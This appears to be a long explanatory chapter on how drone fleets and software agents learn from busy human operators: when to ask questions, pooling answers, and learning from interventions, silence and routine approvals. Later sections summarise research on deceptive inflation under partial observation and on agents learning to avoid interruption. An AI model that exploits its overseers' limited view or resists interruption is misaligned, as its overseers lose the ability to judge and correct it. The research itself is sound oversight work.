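Showing operators a recording of the moment in question before they answer, a method called cued recall, can help them remember it. For the spiral, the software might replay the map, alerts and radio calls from the minute the drone began it. Replays worked well for workload ratings in the NASA simulations described earlier, but judging a search pattern may require details that the recording lacks.

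Operators could also answer questions at an after-action review, a structured discussion of what the team planned, what happened and why. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined many studies and found that these reviews improve later performance, so a company has good reason to hold them anyway. A few comparisons would add little time. Each operator should answer alone before the discussion starts, so that the first person to speak doesn't sway the others.

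Operators could also press a button to mark an event for later comment. When a drone does something odd, the operator presses the button, and the software saves the previous 30 seconds. Brandt, Weiss and Klemmer (2007) used a similar method for diary studies. People sent a short text, picture or voice message when something happened, then used it as a reminder when they wrote the full entry later. Marking also reduces the timing problem with scores, because the operator can pick out the exact moment during the replay. But operators will tend to mark striking events, and will probably mark the fewest when they are busiest.

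People's memories of a task can be wrong even a short time later. Some of McFarlane's participants believed that fewer people had jumped in the scheduled trials, although the number was always 59, because they had missed the people who jumped while puzzles hid the game. A drone operator might likewise remember a flight as uneventful because they were watching another drone. People also give some moments too much weight when they look back. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found that patients' later ratings of a painful medical procedure depended mainly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long it lasted. An operator might similarly judge a 40-minute flight by one near miss.

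McFarlane's questionnaires suggest that comparisons are more reliable than scores after a delay. After sessions of more than two hours, participants' 0-to-10 ratings had almost no relation to how well they had performed. Their rankings of the four methods matched their performance better. The ratings covered things like anxiety and motivation, so they didn't directly test scoring. Still, it seems safer to ask the operator which of two flights was better than to ask for a score out of ten.

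A replay cannot remove hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning what it was. In experiments by Fischhoff (1975), people who knew how a historical event had ended thought that outcome more likely, and they couldn't put the knowledge aside when asked to. Baron and Hershey (1988) found a related effect in which people rated the same decision as better when it happened to turn out well.

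Suppose the spiral reached the damaged bridge early and led to the rescue of someone stranded there. After landing, the operator may prefer the spiral because of the rescue, although the planner couldn't have known anyone was there. If the software learns from this answer, it will favour spirals on later missions where nobody is stranded. Stopping the replay before the rescue wouldn't make the operator forget it. An offline annotator who doesn't know the outcome would be a better judge of the plan.

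Hindsight is sometimes useful, however. If the finished map shows that two flooded streets fell in the spiral's gaps, the operator should take that into account, because gaps are a predictable result of flying a spiral. The question should therefore state whether the operator is rating the decision or the result.

A decision that made sense during the mission may also seem wrong when the operator reviews it afterwards. McFarlane noticed that six people who first played without puzzles took their time over each move. Once interruptions began, they moved the stretcher-bearers early in case a puzzle covered the game. A reviewer who saw the game but not the puzzles might call this hasty. Similarly, an operator may choose strips because they are easy to supervise alongside three other drones, then prefer the spiral when watching it alone. The replay should therefore show all four drones and the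 open alerts.

The order of the clips matters too. Because of the contrast effect that Ramesh and colleagues found, a good flight shown early in the debrief could lower the scores of later ones. Comparing two flights side by side, in random order, should reduce this effect.

A debrief also takes time, and operators may be tired by then. At 25 questions an hour, a four-hour shift would leave 100 for the end. If each required a 20-second replay and an 8-second answer, the operator would need about 47 minutes. The software could instead select the 15 most valuable questions, which would take seven minutes, and send annotators any that don't depend on the operator's memory.

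## What if several systems want the same operator?

The timing rule in the previous section weighs one question's value against the disruption it causes. Suppose each of the four survey drones uses that rule separately. After the operator sends one drone on a new route, the screen goes quiet, and all four drones detect the pause and ask for feedback. Each has allowed for only its own 8-second question, and there is a 77% chance that no drone will need help during those 8 seconds. But answering all four questions takes 32 seconds, which lowers that chance to 34%.

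Each question also delays everything else in the queue. If two drones are already waiting for help, an 8-second question adds 16 seconds to their combined wait. This delay doesn't affect the drone that asked, so software that optimizes for that drone alone will ask too often.

Limiting each system's requests separately doesn't prevent them from overlapping. If each of 100 robots requests help in only 1% of time steps, two or more will be asking at once about 26% of the time, even if their requests are independent. A gust that hits the whole fleet would make the overlap much worse.

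### Allocating people to robots

In 2022, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues modelled the choice of which robot to help as a restless bandit, a mathematical problem in which someone can attend to only a few of many processes while the rest keep changing. One common solution gives each robot a score called a Whittle index, and the operator helps the robot with the highest score. A robot's index is how large a penalty for helping it would make helping it and leaving it alone equally good. A drone drifting towards a power line would have a high index, and one flying a straight strip would have a low one.

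Most research on allocating operators assumes that the robots have finished learning, as Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fleet-DAgger*. An exception is work by Swamy and colleagues, whose software learned a person's priorities while they supervised four robots, then used them to help the person supervise 12. *Fleet-DAgger* is apparently the first full treatment of many robots learning from several people. All the robots run the same control software, so a correction to one of them teaches the whole fleet. At each time step, the method works like this:

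1. The software gives every robot a priority score.
2. Anyone already helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, which prevents rapid switching.
3. Anyone who is free goes to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

The researchers' own scoring rule puts stuck robots first, then robots uncertain what to do, then robots likely to get stuck. Early in training, however, it leaves stuck robots idle so that people can make corrections instead, because the fleet learns more from corrections than from resets.

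Hoque and colleagues judge an allocation by its return on human effort:

Return on human effort = (people / robots) × total reward / (1 + total time people spend helping)

The 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps. In the experiments, the reward was one point per completed task, and the unit of time was 100 steps. Suppose ten people help 100 robots, which complete 2,000 tasks. If helping takes 500 units of time, the return is (10/100) × 2,000/(1 + 500) = 0.40. If the robots learn quickly enough to need only 250 units, the return is 0.80.

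Hoque and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated robots with ten software supervisors. In all three simulations, the robots completed more tasks under their scoring rule than under the alternatives, with a return up to 8.8 times as high. One alternative chose robots at random but used about as much of the supervisors' time, so much of the improvement came from helping the right robots. In the hardest simulation, turning a cube with a robot hand, the rule led to more resets, perhaps because each reset gave a robot another chance to drop the cube.

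In a test with two real people and four robot arms pushing blocks, the rule did only slightly better. People sometimes chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which made the robots uncertain even when they didn't need help. The same thing would happen if a drone asked its operator to choose between strips 24.9 and 25.1 metres apart.

In this model, the people have no other work, always know what each robot is doing, and can switch between robots instantly. The return on human effort counts only the time they spend helping, not the number of switches, unlike LazyDAgger's measure of burden.

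In *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams*, Jo, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested software that moves work from overloaded people to their teammates. The 32 participants monitored security cameras in teams while the software estimated each person's workload from a questionnaire and from physiological and behavioural data. It used both kinds of measure because sensors can fail and people might exaggerate their workload to get less work. The researchers also stress the importance of asking for consent before moving work. A drone company could likewise send a feedback question to its least busy operator, unless only one operator knew enough to answer it.

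### Searching, working or asking

A software agent that lacks information can often look for it instead of asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with two coding agents. One is building a daily sales report and needs the time zone that defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both could ask the same developer, but the answers might already be in the project's records.

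In each period of the model, an agent can either search the records for an answer or do work that doesn't depend on it. The agent can also submit a question to a person, who is available with probability a in each period and answers at most one question at a time. While the question waits, the agent can keep searching or working, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer.

After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

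q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

Here p is the probability that the answer is in the records, and α is the probability that one search finds it if it is there. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 chance of success. If it fails, the second has a chance of 0.15/0.70 = 0.21, and if that fails too, the third has a chance of 0.075/0.55 = 0.14. The chance falls because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer.

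For an agent with no other work left, it is worth searching while a question waits as long as:

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

If a search costs 0.1, the person's answering time costs 1, each period of delay costs 1, and the average wait for the person is two periods, the agent should give up after five failed searches. With these values, it should ask at once and keep searching if notifying the person costs 1.5 or less, but ask only after three failed searches if notifying them costs 8.

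An agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because it can work while it waits. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of work is added. The number of questions a system asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses someone's attention.

### Why a ranking isn't enough

When several agents have questions for the same operator, a natural approach is to score each question based on its own task and have the operator answer the highest-scoring question first. The score could combine the task's urgency with the chance of finding the answer in the records. A Whittle index is a score of this kind. Wang and colleagues prove that in their model no such score is always optimal.

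The proof uses three tasks. Each period of delay costs 4 for task A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. The chance that the answer is in the records is 75% for A, 10% for B and zero for C. The person is always available, and one search shows whether the records contain the answer. The table shows the expected total cost.

| Tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
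| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B, the operator should answer A first because it is urgent. If C is added, the operator should answer B first, even though A and B haven't changed. While the operator answers B, A's agent searches, and 75% of the time it finds the answer itself, which leaves the operator free for C. A score based on each task alone can't produce both orders, because it ranks A and B the same way whether or not C is present.

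Calculating the best plan for all tasks together quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy solves smaller problems instead. It calculates the cost of each task if it had a person to itself, and the cost of each pair of tasks if they shared one. The price of sharing is the difference:

Price = cost of both tasks with one person − cost of each task with its own person

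The policy estimates the total cost of a situation by adding up the individual costs and the cost for every pair. In each period it chooses the actions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

In the simplest case, where neither agent can find its own answer or do any other work, the price is the smaller of the two delay costs divided by a. If the tasks' delay costs are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time (a = 0.5), the less urgent task waits an extra two periods on average, so the price is 2. Including these prices makes agents search more, because an agent that finds its own answer also frees the person for the others.

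Wang and colleagues compared the policy with others on 864 simulated cases of three or four tasks:

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from using the pairwise policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | – |
| Same method without the prices | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

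The savings of 18% to 31% over the simple rules come mostly from deciding sensibly whether to search or ask. The prices themselves save only 1.1% in these small cases, though this rises to 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks. An operator with four drones might gain little from the prices, while someone with dozens of software agents could gain more.

The policy also needs a good estimate of how often the person is available. When Wang and colleagues made it underestimate the probability of availability by 0.2, its average cost rose to 0.74% above the optimum, and the method without prices did slightly better. Errors of that size seem likely for a drone operator, whose availability changes with the wind. People also tend to check in for a while and answer several questions in a row, whereas availability in the model is independent in each period.

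In another test, language-model agents chose suppliers while a script played the person. When searching was expensive and the person was available a quarter of the time, the prices saved an average of 11.2%. The savings varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, but the average was close to the 9.4% the model predicted. The prices made no difference when searching was expensive but the person was always available.

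### People running several software agents

In software work, AI agents already often wait for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in agents' sessions came from waiting for human input. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AI company's staff, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and employees had begun building tools to monitor the agents.

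Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, so the cost of delay in Wang and colleagues' model is unknown. If nobody needs an agent's work until tomorrow, the agent can wait all afternoon with little harm.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of how people use its Codex agent, reports that more than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the heaviest 1% of daily users within the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. That is equivalent to running more than seven agents throughout an eight-hour day, or two or three around the clock. These figures measure how much work people delegate, but not how much attention they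 give it or how well they judge the results. OpenAI's staff also aren't typical users, because they have unlimited use of the software.

Long and colleagues' experiment with ParallelPilot gives better evidence about attention. ParallelPilot's dashboard showed every agent's status in one place, and an agent's card turned yellow and blinked when it needed input. Developers' ratings of how well they noticed when agents finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2 out of 7, and their ratings of the mental effort of tracking agents fell from 4.6 to 2.8. But nine of the 16 developers said the tool didn't change how easily they could check an agent's output. One said they were less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work deeply. A shared list of feedback questions might likewise help operators notice the questions without improving their answers.

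Chen and Chen (2026), in *JarvisBench*, tested software that sits between a user and several agents and decides when to ask the user something. They measured its attention efficiency:

Attention efficiency = (score with the software − score without it) / (100 × average number of requests)

On ten projects that each involved two or three lines of work, the software raised average scores by 12.5 to 28.2 points, depending on which model did the work. It made no more than one request per project on average. However, a language model played the user, so the results don't show how a busy person would respond. The software was also compared with agents that couldn't ask the user anything.

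The model that chose the questions also affected the results. With the same agents doing the work, one model gained 28.2 points from an average of 1.0 requests, an efficiency of 0.28. Another gained 12.4 points from an average of 0.3 requests, an efficiency of 0.41. The second was more efficient but left the projects in a much worse state. A company that maximised this ratio, or the return on human effort, might stop after one very useful question when the next was still worth asking.

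### When the answer is reward feedback

No drone has to wait for the operator to compare last week's search patterns, whereas an agent with an unanswered question about time zones may be unable to finish its task. In Wang and colleagues' model, these comparisons would therefore have a delay cost close to zero. The cost of sharing the operator would then also be close to zero, provided that the operator dealt with everything else first. This supports a rule that the survey should never put a feedback question ahead of a drone that needs help.

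Even under this rule, a feedback question can delay help, because a new problem can arise while the operator is already comparing patterns. The model leaves this out because it starts with a fixed set of tasks. On a busy shift, the software might also never ask any feedback questions, so the drones would keep needing help with the same problems. Fleet-DAgger's early training period avoids this by putting learning ahead of some of the current work. A drone company could instead set aside a few minutes for feedback questions after landing.

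The benefit of feedback is also spread across the fleet. Suppose an answer about search patterns would save 10 seconds for each of a company's 40 drones. Interrupting a calm operator takes 14 seconds in the earlier example, so software that counted only its own drone's saving wouldn't ask, and the fleet would miss the chance to save 400 seconds. Separate rules for each drone can therefore produce too many questions, because they ignore the delays to other drones, or too few, because they ignore the benefits to those drones.

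Once the operator has answered one drone's question, the same question from another drone is worth much less. It would therefore make sense for one program to collect the feedback questions from all the drones, merge duplicates and choose among the rest by their value to the whole fleet.

Wang and colleagues also assume that every answer is right, which is a bigger problem for reward feedback than for a question about time zones, because hurried comparisons are less reliable. A long queue could make people hurry, so an extra question might make the other answers less accurate as well as later, but the pairwise price includes only the delay.

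### Pooling answers

Pooling means applying one answer to every similar system. Asking a separate 8-second question for each of the 40 drones would take 320 seconds of operators' time, while asking once would take 8. Chen and Chen's projects use a form of pooling, since each contains a decision that affects several lines of work, and the user can guide them all with one answer.

But pooling also spreads mistakes. If operators are right 90% of the time and answer separately for each drone, about four of the 40 drones will use the wrong pattern. With one pooled answer, there is a 10% chance that all 40 will. The average number of wrong drones is the same, but it is easier for the rest of the fleet to make up for four poor flights than for the company to repeat all 40.

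Asking a few operators and taking the majority answer reduces the risk:

| Number of answers | Total time | Chance the fleet gets the wrong pattern if each answer is 90% accurate | Chance if each is 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 s | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 24 s | 2.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 40 s | 0.9% | 16% |

Three careful answers are better than five hurried ones, so it is worth waiting until operators have time. The table applies only if operators' mistakes are independent, so it doesn't cover biases they share. A reward model pools many answers, so it would spread a shared bias to every drone.

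Systems that look similar may also need different answers. An operator who prefers strips over a flooded town might prefer a spiral over open farmland, where gaps matter less. Statisticians often handle this with partial pooling, which starts each area with the fleet's shared estimate and moves it towards local answers as they accumulate. With n local answers, the estimate could be:

Estimate = (n × local average + m × fleet average) / (n + m)

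The value of m is the number of local answers that count as much as the fleet's average. If m is 10, two farmland answers have a weight of one sixth, and 30 have three quarters. A new area would then need few questions at first. A mistake in the shared estimate would fade where operators kept giving local answers but remain where nobody answered.

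## What can be learned from interventions, and from silence?

When the operator halts the first drone short of the power line, the software can learn from the halt without asking a question. But interventions can't replace feedback questions, because operators take over only when something is wrong enough to justify the effort. They wouldn't halt a drone just because strips would have been slightly better than a spiral. Interventions should also be rare in a well-run survey, so the software has to interpret the long periods when the operator did nothing.

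### Learning from a takeover

The most direct method is to copy what the operator did. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, had a driver supervise a car that was learning to weave between stationary cars. The driver took the wheel whenever the car seemed unsafe and gave it back once the danger had passed. After each round, the software added these examples to its training data:

New examples = {(what the car observed, what the driver did), for every moment the driver had control}

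DAgger, a method that preceded HG-DAgger, switches control between the person and the software at random, which can make the steering seem to lag and change how people drive. In tests on a real car with simulated obstacles, software trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. Software trained with DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while software trained only on ordinary driving had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this was too little driving for firm conclusions. They also warn that HG-DAgger doesn't suit work in which the expert can't quickly notice danger and react, which may be true of a person watching four drones.

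Copying the halt at the power line would teach the drone to stop when it is about to hit something, but nothing about the turn that took it there. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, also use what happened just before. Their system, Sirius, sorts its data into demonstrations, interventions, the robot's last 15 actions before each intervention, and the robot's other actions. It then gives each example a weight:

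Weight = share the class should have / share the class has

The data should be weighted so that interventions make up half of the total, demonstrations keep their original share, the 15 actions before each intervention get zero weight, and the robot's other actions make up the rest. Suppose the drones' data are 20% demonstrations, 5% interventions, 3% actions just before an intervention and 72% other flying. The weights are then 1 for demonstrations, 10 for interventions, 0 for the actions just before an intervention and 0.42 for other flying.

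Sirius improved success rates over the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. In one task, it did at least as well when it kept only the 500 runs with the most interventions as when it kept all of its more than 3,000 runs.

The 15 actions take about two seconds, the average reaction time that Liu and colleagues observed. If a busy drone operator takes four seconds to react, the first two seconds of the mistake will stay in the data and the drone will learn to copy them. Each task also had only one operator, who had no extra questions to answer but had to watch the robot constantly, with full attention.

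Both methods assume that the takeover is worth copying. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. It gives the action just before an intervention a reward of −1 and every other action 0, then learns by trial and error to collect as few penalties as possible. Because it counts future penalties, it also learns to avoid earlier actions that lead to an intervention. The operator has to recognise a bad situation but doesn't have to fly out of it well.

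Luo and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated robot hand that turns a pen, with programs of varying skill as the experts. A score of 100 matches the performance of a very good expert.

| Expert's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with interventions at random moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| About 40 | 60 | 81 | 34 |
| About 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |

The last column shows that most of the information is in the timing of the interventions. If a drone operator steps in partly based on when they are free, the timing will be less informative about the drones. With a real person supervising a robot arm, RLIF took six rounds, or about 20 minutes, to learn to fit a peg into a tight hole every time.

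Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned behaviour can fall short of the best possible:

Shortfall ≤ expert's shortfall + δε/(1 − γ)

The expert's shortfall refers to the expert's own skill or the standard by which they judge the robot, whichever is better. δ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the expert steps in, ε is how often the learned actions differ from the expert's or the standard's, and γ is the weight each step gets relative to the one before. An operator who only has time for serious problems has a larger δ, which weakens the guarantee. The proof also assumes that the expert steps in on more than half of the actions that cross the δ threshold. The main simulated experts did so 95% of the time.

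An intervention can also update a reward model directly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats a halt as a choice between two flights, the one that stopped there and the one the drone would otherwise have flown:

P(halt) = exp(bR(stopped)) / (exp(bR(stopped)) + exp(bR(continued)))

This is the usual preference formula, except that nobody showed the operator the options. Suppose the software assigns equal probability to two possibilities. Either the operator cares a lot about distance from power lines, which makes stopping better by two units of reward, or they care little, which makes continuing better by two. With b = 1, the operator would halt the drone 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. If the operator halts the drone, the software should raise the probability that they care a lot from 50% to 88%.

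The paper warns that software may guess wrongly which options the operator was considering. If the operator halted the drone to let a rescue helicopter pass, the drone's distance from the power line was not the reason. The paper also suggests learning from the type of feedback someone chooses, since a person who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it. But a busy operator may halt a drone only because that takes one click and redrawing its route takes ten.

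The methods differ most in how they treat the rest of the flight:

| Method | What the software learns from a halt | What it learns when the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | To copy the operator's actions | Nothing |
| Sirius | To copy the operator's actions, but not the 15 before them | To copy the drone's own actions, with less weight |
| RLIF | To avoid what led to the halt | That no penalty was due |
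| Implicit choice | That stopping was probably better | That continuing was probably better |

### Corrections to software agents

People who work with software agents intervene far more often. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents on public projects. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. About half of all turns therefore contained an unrequested judgement, although the agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification.

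A language model sorted the messages into these categories, and the programmers were early adopters who had agreed to publish their sessions, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. A correction also doesn't always mean the agent did badly, because in some sessions users changed their goal halfway through. Software that treated every change of direction as a penalty would learn to avoid work that was right when the agent did it.

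The more immediate problem is that agents repeat mistakes after someone has corrected them. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, turned corrections from real coding sessions into 29 checks, such as whether the agent had cleaned up its temporary files. They then gave six models new tasks without repeating the corrections:

| What the agent received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
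| Memories of earlier corrections, retrieved by a standard tool | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in plain language | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, with checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Plain-language rules account for more than half of the improvement, and the checks for most of the rest. Agents often acknowledged a rule, or even repeated it in their plan, but then didn't follow it.

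TellOnce creates the rules and checks automatically, without retraining the model:

1. It looks for a correction in the user's message and decides whether it should apply beyond the current task.
2. It records the requested behaviour, where it applies and any exceptions, and reconciles them with the existing rules.
3. It writes a check that specifies what evidence to look at and what counts as a violation.
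4. A separate call to a language model tests the check on examples. If the check is unreliable, the rule remains as advice.
5. In later tasks, the software can block a forbidden action or ask the agent to revise its work.

In tests with simulated users, agents using TellOnce violated preferences less often than agents using any other method, for all six combinations of model and benchmark. On one benchmark, their violation rate was 19 to 42 percentage points lower than with the best alternative, and task performance stayed about the same.

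Drone software could use the same idea. If the operator moves a route and says "keep 50 metres from that line", the software could check every later route against that rule without asking again. It would have to work out whether "that line" means one power line, all power lines or only those upwind. TellOnce leaves a rule inactive if its meaning is unclear, and the drone software could ask about the scope after the drone lands. A check suits a fixed requirement like this one better than a choice between strips and spirals, which depends on how much coverage the operator would give up for speed.

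### Reasons for doing nothing

Now suppose that the third drone passes 20 metres from a power line and the operator doesn't react. There are several possible reasons:

- They saw the drone and thought 20 metres was fine.
- They were looking at another drone.
- They saw the problem but were busy with a worse one.
- They thought the drone was too close, but decided that halting it would waste more time than the risk justified.

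Only the first is approval. The last is also a judgement, but the operator would still have preferred a wider turn.

Under the halt formula, if the operator saw the drone and could have acted, silence should lower the software's confidence that the operator cares a lot about power lines from 50% to 12%. But suppose the operator notices only 30% of such events. Someone who cares a lot would then halt the drone 0.3 × 88% = 26% of the time and stay silent 74% of the time. Someone who cares little would stay silent 96% of the time. Silence should therefore lower the software's confidence only to 0.74/(0.74 + 0.96), or about 43%.

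A halt still raises the confidence to 88%, because the 30% applies equally to both kinds of operator and cancels out. An intervention is therefore just as informative when the operator is busy, even though silence loses most of its value as evidence.

### Dividing by the catch rate

The same mistake can make software prefer the wrong behaviour. Suppose the drones fly 100 spirals in calm periods and 100 sets of strips in busy ones, and that each type of pattern brings a drone dangerously close to an obstacle 10 times in total. The operator catches 90% of these failures in calm periods and 30% in busy ones.

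| | Spirals, in calm periods | Strips, in busy periods |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 30% |
| Interventions on record | 9 | 3 |
| Interventions / catch rate | 10 | 10 |

Software that treats silence as approval will count 9 failures against 3 for strips, and so rank strips higher. More flights would increase its confidence without correcting the error. Workload makes strips look better than they are here, whereas it made them look worse in the earlier example of hurried comparisons. A company can't assume that errors from different kinds of feedback will cancel out, because they may differ in size.

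Dividing each count by its catch rate recovers the 10 failures for each pattern, but the records don't contain the catch rate, because nobody records the failures that everyone missed. Three interventions are consistent with 10 failures and a catch rate of 30%, or with 4 failures and a rate of 75%. If the company believes its busy operators catch half of all failures, it will estimate 6 failures for the strips and still prefer them.

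The corrected number is also less precise. With 10 failures and a 30% catch rate, the operator might easily catch 2 or 5 instead of 3, and the estimate would be 7 or 17. There is a 3% chance that they would catch none, and the estimate would then be zero.

The catch rate also varies within each level of workload. Operators will notice a drone that stops in mid-air more often than one whose pictures are slightly blurred. Expectations matter too, as in the earlier experiment, where people missed more of the needed corrections with a poor robot than with a good one. The rate may also change over a shift or as the drones improve, since operators who rarely find a problem may look less often.

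SWE-chat's data have a similar gap. Baumann and colleagues' success ratings averaged 73 out of 100, but cover only the sessions in the dataset. They calculate that the true average would be 59 if 20% of all sessions were missing because users had abandoned them, and each deserved a zero.

### Routine approval

Clicking "approve" looks more informative than silence, because the person did something. It may not be. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of requests for permission. By the entropy formula used earlier for choosing questions, an answer can then carry at most this much information:

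−0.93 log₂ 0.93 − 0.07 log₂ 0.07 = 0.37 bits

Most of the 0.37 bits comes from refusals. A refusal carries 3.8 bits of information, while an approval carries only 0.1 because it is easy to predict.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%, which lowers the limit to 0.19 bits. But when the agent showed people a whole plan, they rejected 39% of plans, so each answer could carry up to 0.96 bits. This is some reason to ask operators to approve a route for a whole block instead of each turn in it.

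These are upper limits, and someone who clicks "approve" 93% of the time without reading conveys no information. To find out how carefully people read, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

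Suppose that 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous, and that reviewers refuse 13.6% of the dangerous ones and 3% of the safe ones. An approval then lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1% to 0.89%. Software that learned from the approval as if someone had checked the command would greatly overestimate the evidence that the command is safe.

Refusals need the same correction as interventions. To estimate how many dangerous commands an agent proposed, a company would multiply the number of dangerous commands refused by about 6 early in a session and by about 20 late in one. Without this correction, an agent that became dangerous only late in long sessions would look safer than it was.

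The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support a change that replaces most permission requests with automatic checks. But the fall during the session was measured among testers under the same conditions, and it fits the worry that people stop reading requests when they approve nearly all of them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, so an agent's actions in those sessions have no refusals on record either.

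### When people see only part of what happened

Even a careful operator can judge only what they see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when software learns from such judgements and assumes that the person saw everything. In their model, the person sees a partial record, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers whichever behaviour seems better on average under that belief. Two kinds of error can result:

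Overestimate = max(0, apparent reward − true reward)

Underestimate = max(0, true reward − apparent reward)

Suppose the operator's map shows which streets the drones have covered but not how sharp the pictures are. A drone that flies too fast to take sharp pictures will still appear to have done a complete survey, so the operator will overrate it. The operator may also underrate a careful drone if the map is slow to update.

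Lang and colleagues prove that software trained this way can go wrong in only two ways. The theorem compares the behaviour that looks best to the person with the behaviour that really is best. If neither belongs in both categories, then the one that looks best must do at least one of these:

- It increases the average overestimate and looks better as a result. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The blurred but complete-looking survey is an example.
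- It reduces the average underestimate but does the job less well. They call this overjustification. A drone might fly back over finished streets so that the operator can see they are finished, and run low on battery.

The definition of deceptive inflation refers only to errors and rewards, so software can meet it without intending to deceive. The training favours whatever looks good, including some behaviour that isn't good.

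The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record, that the software learns from unlimited comparisons, and that the operator's beliefs stay fixed. It doesn't give the size of the loss. If the operator knew exactly how the drones behaved in general and reasoned perfectly, the errors would average out, but Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic. A more practical reply is that operators who find blurred pictures after landing will become suspicious of fast flights. This suspicion helps, but it may also lead them to underestimate good flights, which encourages overjustification.

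Another remedy is to tell the software what the operator could see. In four small simulated tests where ordinary training failed, this produced the best behaviour in three. But it can't recover information that the feedback never contained. Suppose two outcomes look identical to the operator, who thinks the first is 60% likely. The operator's choices can reveal only the average reward, 0.6R₁ + 0.4R₂. If that average is 5, both outcomes might be worth 5, or the first might be worth 9 and the second −1. More feedback from the same view won't show which. If the view leaves no such ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that a small error in modelling what the operator believes causes only a small error in the rewards.

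Showing people more doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people who reviewed a web-browsing agent's work. In the first, people had a full list of the agent's steps and could watch it work, but when they asked it to compare aquarium ticket prices, ten of the 12 results were still wrong. One person ordering food read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket held two.

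A redesigned display then helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Some defended wrong answers because the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The studies were small, but they suggest that a drone company shouldn't treat a judgement as fully informed just because all the data were on the screen.

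### Should a system learn from being interrupted?

Sometimes a system should ignore an intervention. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for a trip outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owner wanted the boxes fetched and interrupted it only because of the rain.

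"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a system as safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change what it eventually learns to do. The system should end up acting as if nobody would interrupt it again, so that it has no reason to prevent or seek interruptions.

Whether a system has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to a discounted estimate of what comes next:

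Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose a drone reaches the river bank, where continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 2, and the operator stops it half the time to let a helicopter pass. Q-learning uses 10 every time, but Sarsa uses 10 half the time and 2 the other half. Sarsa's estimate therefore settles around 6, and the drone may learn to avoid the river bank. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

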